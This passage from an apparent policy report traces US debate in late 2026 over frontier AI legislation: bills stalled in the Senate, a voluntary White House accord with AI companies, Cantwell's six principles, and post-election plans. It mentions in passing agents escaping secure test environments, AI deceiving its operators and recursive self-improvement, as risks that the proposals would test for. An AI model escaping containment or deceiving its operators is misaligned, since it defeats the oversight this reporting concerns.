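Cruz's objection alone was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risk. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges." He also insisted that a federal standard deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner"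 and that both parties had to be involved.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models was a recent example of what worried him about the Commerce Department. Courts could protect companies from arbitrary orders of that kind, but they are less suited to deciding quickly whether a model is dangerous, because few judges know much about AI and hearings take time. A law could let officials act first in an emergency and give the company a prompt appeal, much as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

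The complaint about haste was partly fair, because passing the bill would have created a new regulator without a hearing, a markup or even a bill number. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have examined such a bill in public. S. 2938 had spent a year there, and Cruz's own negotiations were also closed.

Lau and colleagues count two AI safety bills, including Warner's, that Republican senators stopped members from fast-tracking in September. Hawley remained an exception in his party. In a Washington Post article published the same day, he called for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds.

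#### The White House accord

While the Senate debated, Trump had lunch with AI industry leaders. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed an accord with him. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," Roll Call reported.

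When asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson, who had attended the lunch, welcomed the industry's principles and its "layers of internal and external review." He said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but did not commit to any legislation.

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, the president signed an accord that treats frontier AI as needing controls and outside audits. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Its commitments overlap with the plans and audits in the FRONTIER Act, so the administration and the bill's sponsors were closer on methods than they sounded.

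The FRONTIER Act and the accord differed mainly in enforcement. A company that broke the act would face fines, while a signatory that dropped its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The accord also covered only the companies that signed, and the most reckless company may be the least likely to sign.

### Cantwell's six principles

On October 7, Cantwell published her own framework. It had no legislative text, but she had chaired the Commerce Committee until January 2025 and would probably chair it again if Democrats won the Senate. Her six principles covered federal safety standards, continuous testing, transparency and accountability, partnerships between government and industry, protection for children and workers, and international cooperation.

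The central proposal was for NIST to write enforceable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from secure test environments. The last item reflects the summer's events. Government and outside experts would test models continuously, and developers would disclose risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models would have specialized standards.

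In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), Cantwell proposed barring developers from releasing covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met the standards. This is close to what Amodei and Yoshua Bengio asked senators for in 2023, and it is stricter than S. 2938, which does not make release depend on test results. Under Cantwell's proposal, an auditor rather than a licensing agency could block a release.

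Cantwell's position had changed a lot since May 2025, when she was almost as eager for speed as Cruz. Earlier in 2026 she had cosponsored S. 3952, which provides only for voluntary standards. An aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill and that the aim was bipartisan legislation. The aide suggested that national security experts should test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. That division makes sense because secrecy is important for the first kind of test and a variety of methods is important for the second. The penalties were undecided, but the aide mentioned both civil and criminal ones.

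| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Power over models | Position by early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | No release for developers that don't cooperate | In committee; sponsors had asked for a vote |
| Kill switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | No testing in Roll Call's summary | Homeland Security could order shutdowns | Awaiting action in the House |
| Duty of care (Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz) | Government auditors | Government could block a release, subject to the courts | Talks at a standstill |
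| AI Safety Board (Warner, Schatz) | Board has access 45 days before release | Enforceable standards | Cruz had objected |
| Six principles (Cantwell) | Government and outside experts | No release before a successful audit | No bill text |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None | In effect, but voluntary |

By October, members of both parties were discussing outside testing or audits of some kind, which few had supported at the 2025 hearings. They still disagreed about whether a bad result should stop a release, who should make that decision, and what powers states should lose in return.

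### The elections and the next Congress

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the November elections, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Republicans kept control of both chambers until the new Congress met in January 2027. In a November 19 letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) said Democrats could hold "as many as 56 seats" in the Senate after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

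AI seems to have mattered to voters. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56 percent of voters named AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. But the question combined two subjects, so someone worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone worried about loss of control. Concern about data centers probably explains much of the 56 percent. In the same poll, 76 percent opposed building a new data center in their community, and voters favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centers. The result gave Democrats a reason to act on AI, though not necessarily on frontier safety first.

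John Hickenlooper of Colorado addressed his letter to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for majority leader. He asked them for a "day-one plan" that included support for outside evaluators, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human direction. In May 2025, Hickenlooper had asked Altman about voluntary evaluations.

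His other main proposal was a select committee on AI, a special panel set up for one subject. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already called for one, and his office listed the hearings and studies he wanted from it, on topics from national security to jobs and children. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on the day of the White House accord, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

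Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper with a three-part plan. He would bring bipartisan AI bills on safety, affordability and national security to the floor, set up a joint committee of both chambers, and have existing committees oversee the industry more closely. The safety bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Giella quoted Van Hollen as wanting "enforceable guardrails today" while Congress worked on a long-term framework.

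Before the election, Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, Solender reported. Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were starting an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus also planned to begin work on a federal framework. It would probably give more attention to the costs of regulation for small firms, while Lieu had his kill switch bill to promote.

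A select committee could hold the public hearings that Congress had not held in the autumn. The House China committee, also a select committee, had held the 2025 hearing with the most discussion of loss of control. But select committees often can't send bills to the floor, and Hickenlooper wanted his to "complement" the existing committees. So the Commerce Committee would probably still handle the main safety bills in the Senate. Cantwell's likely return as its chair could matter more than any new panel, because she would choose the witnesses and decide which bills got a markup.

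Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Hawley and a few others might vote with them on a testing bill. Overriding a veto would be far harder because it takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would mean 11 Republicans in the Senate if all 100 senators voted. Trump's statements on regulation in November were mixed. He told reporters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters, and later told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

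The administration meanwhile continued with the accord. On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until January 31, so the companies would have to choose their auditors before knowing everything the auditors should check.

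Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats in late November as still debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Two weeks later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also presented safety as work ahead of the party. In early December there was no sign of the lame-duck markup Cruz had mentioned. S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill would expire with the 119th Congress within weeks, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January.
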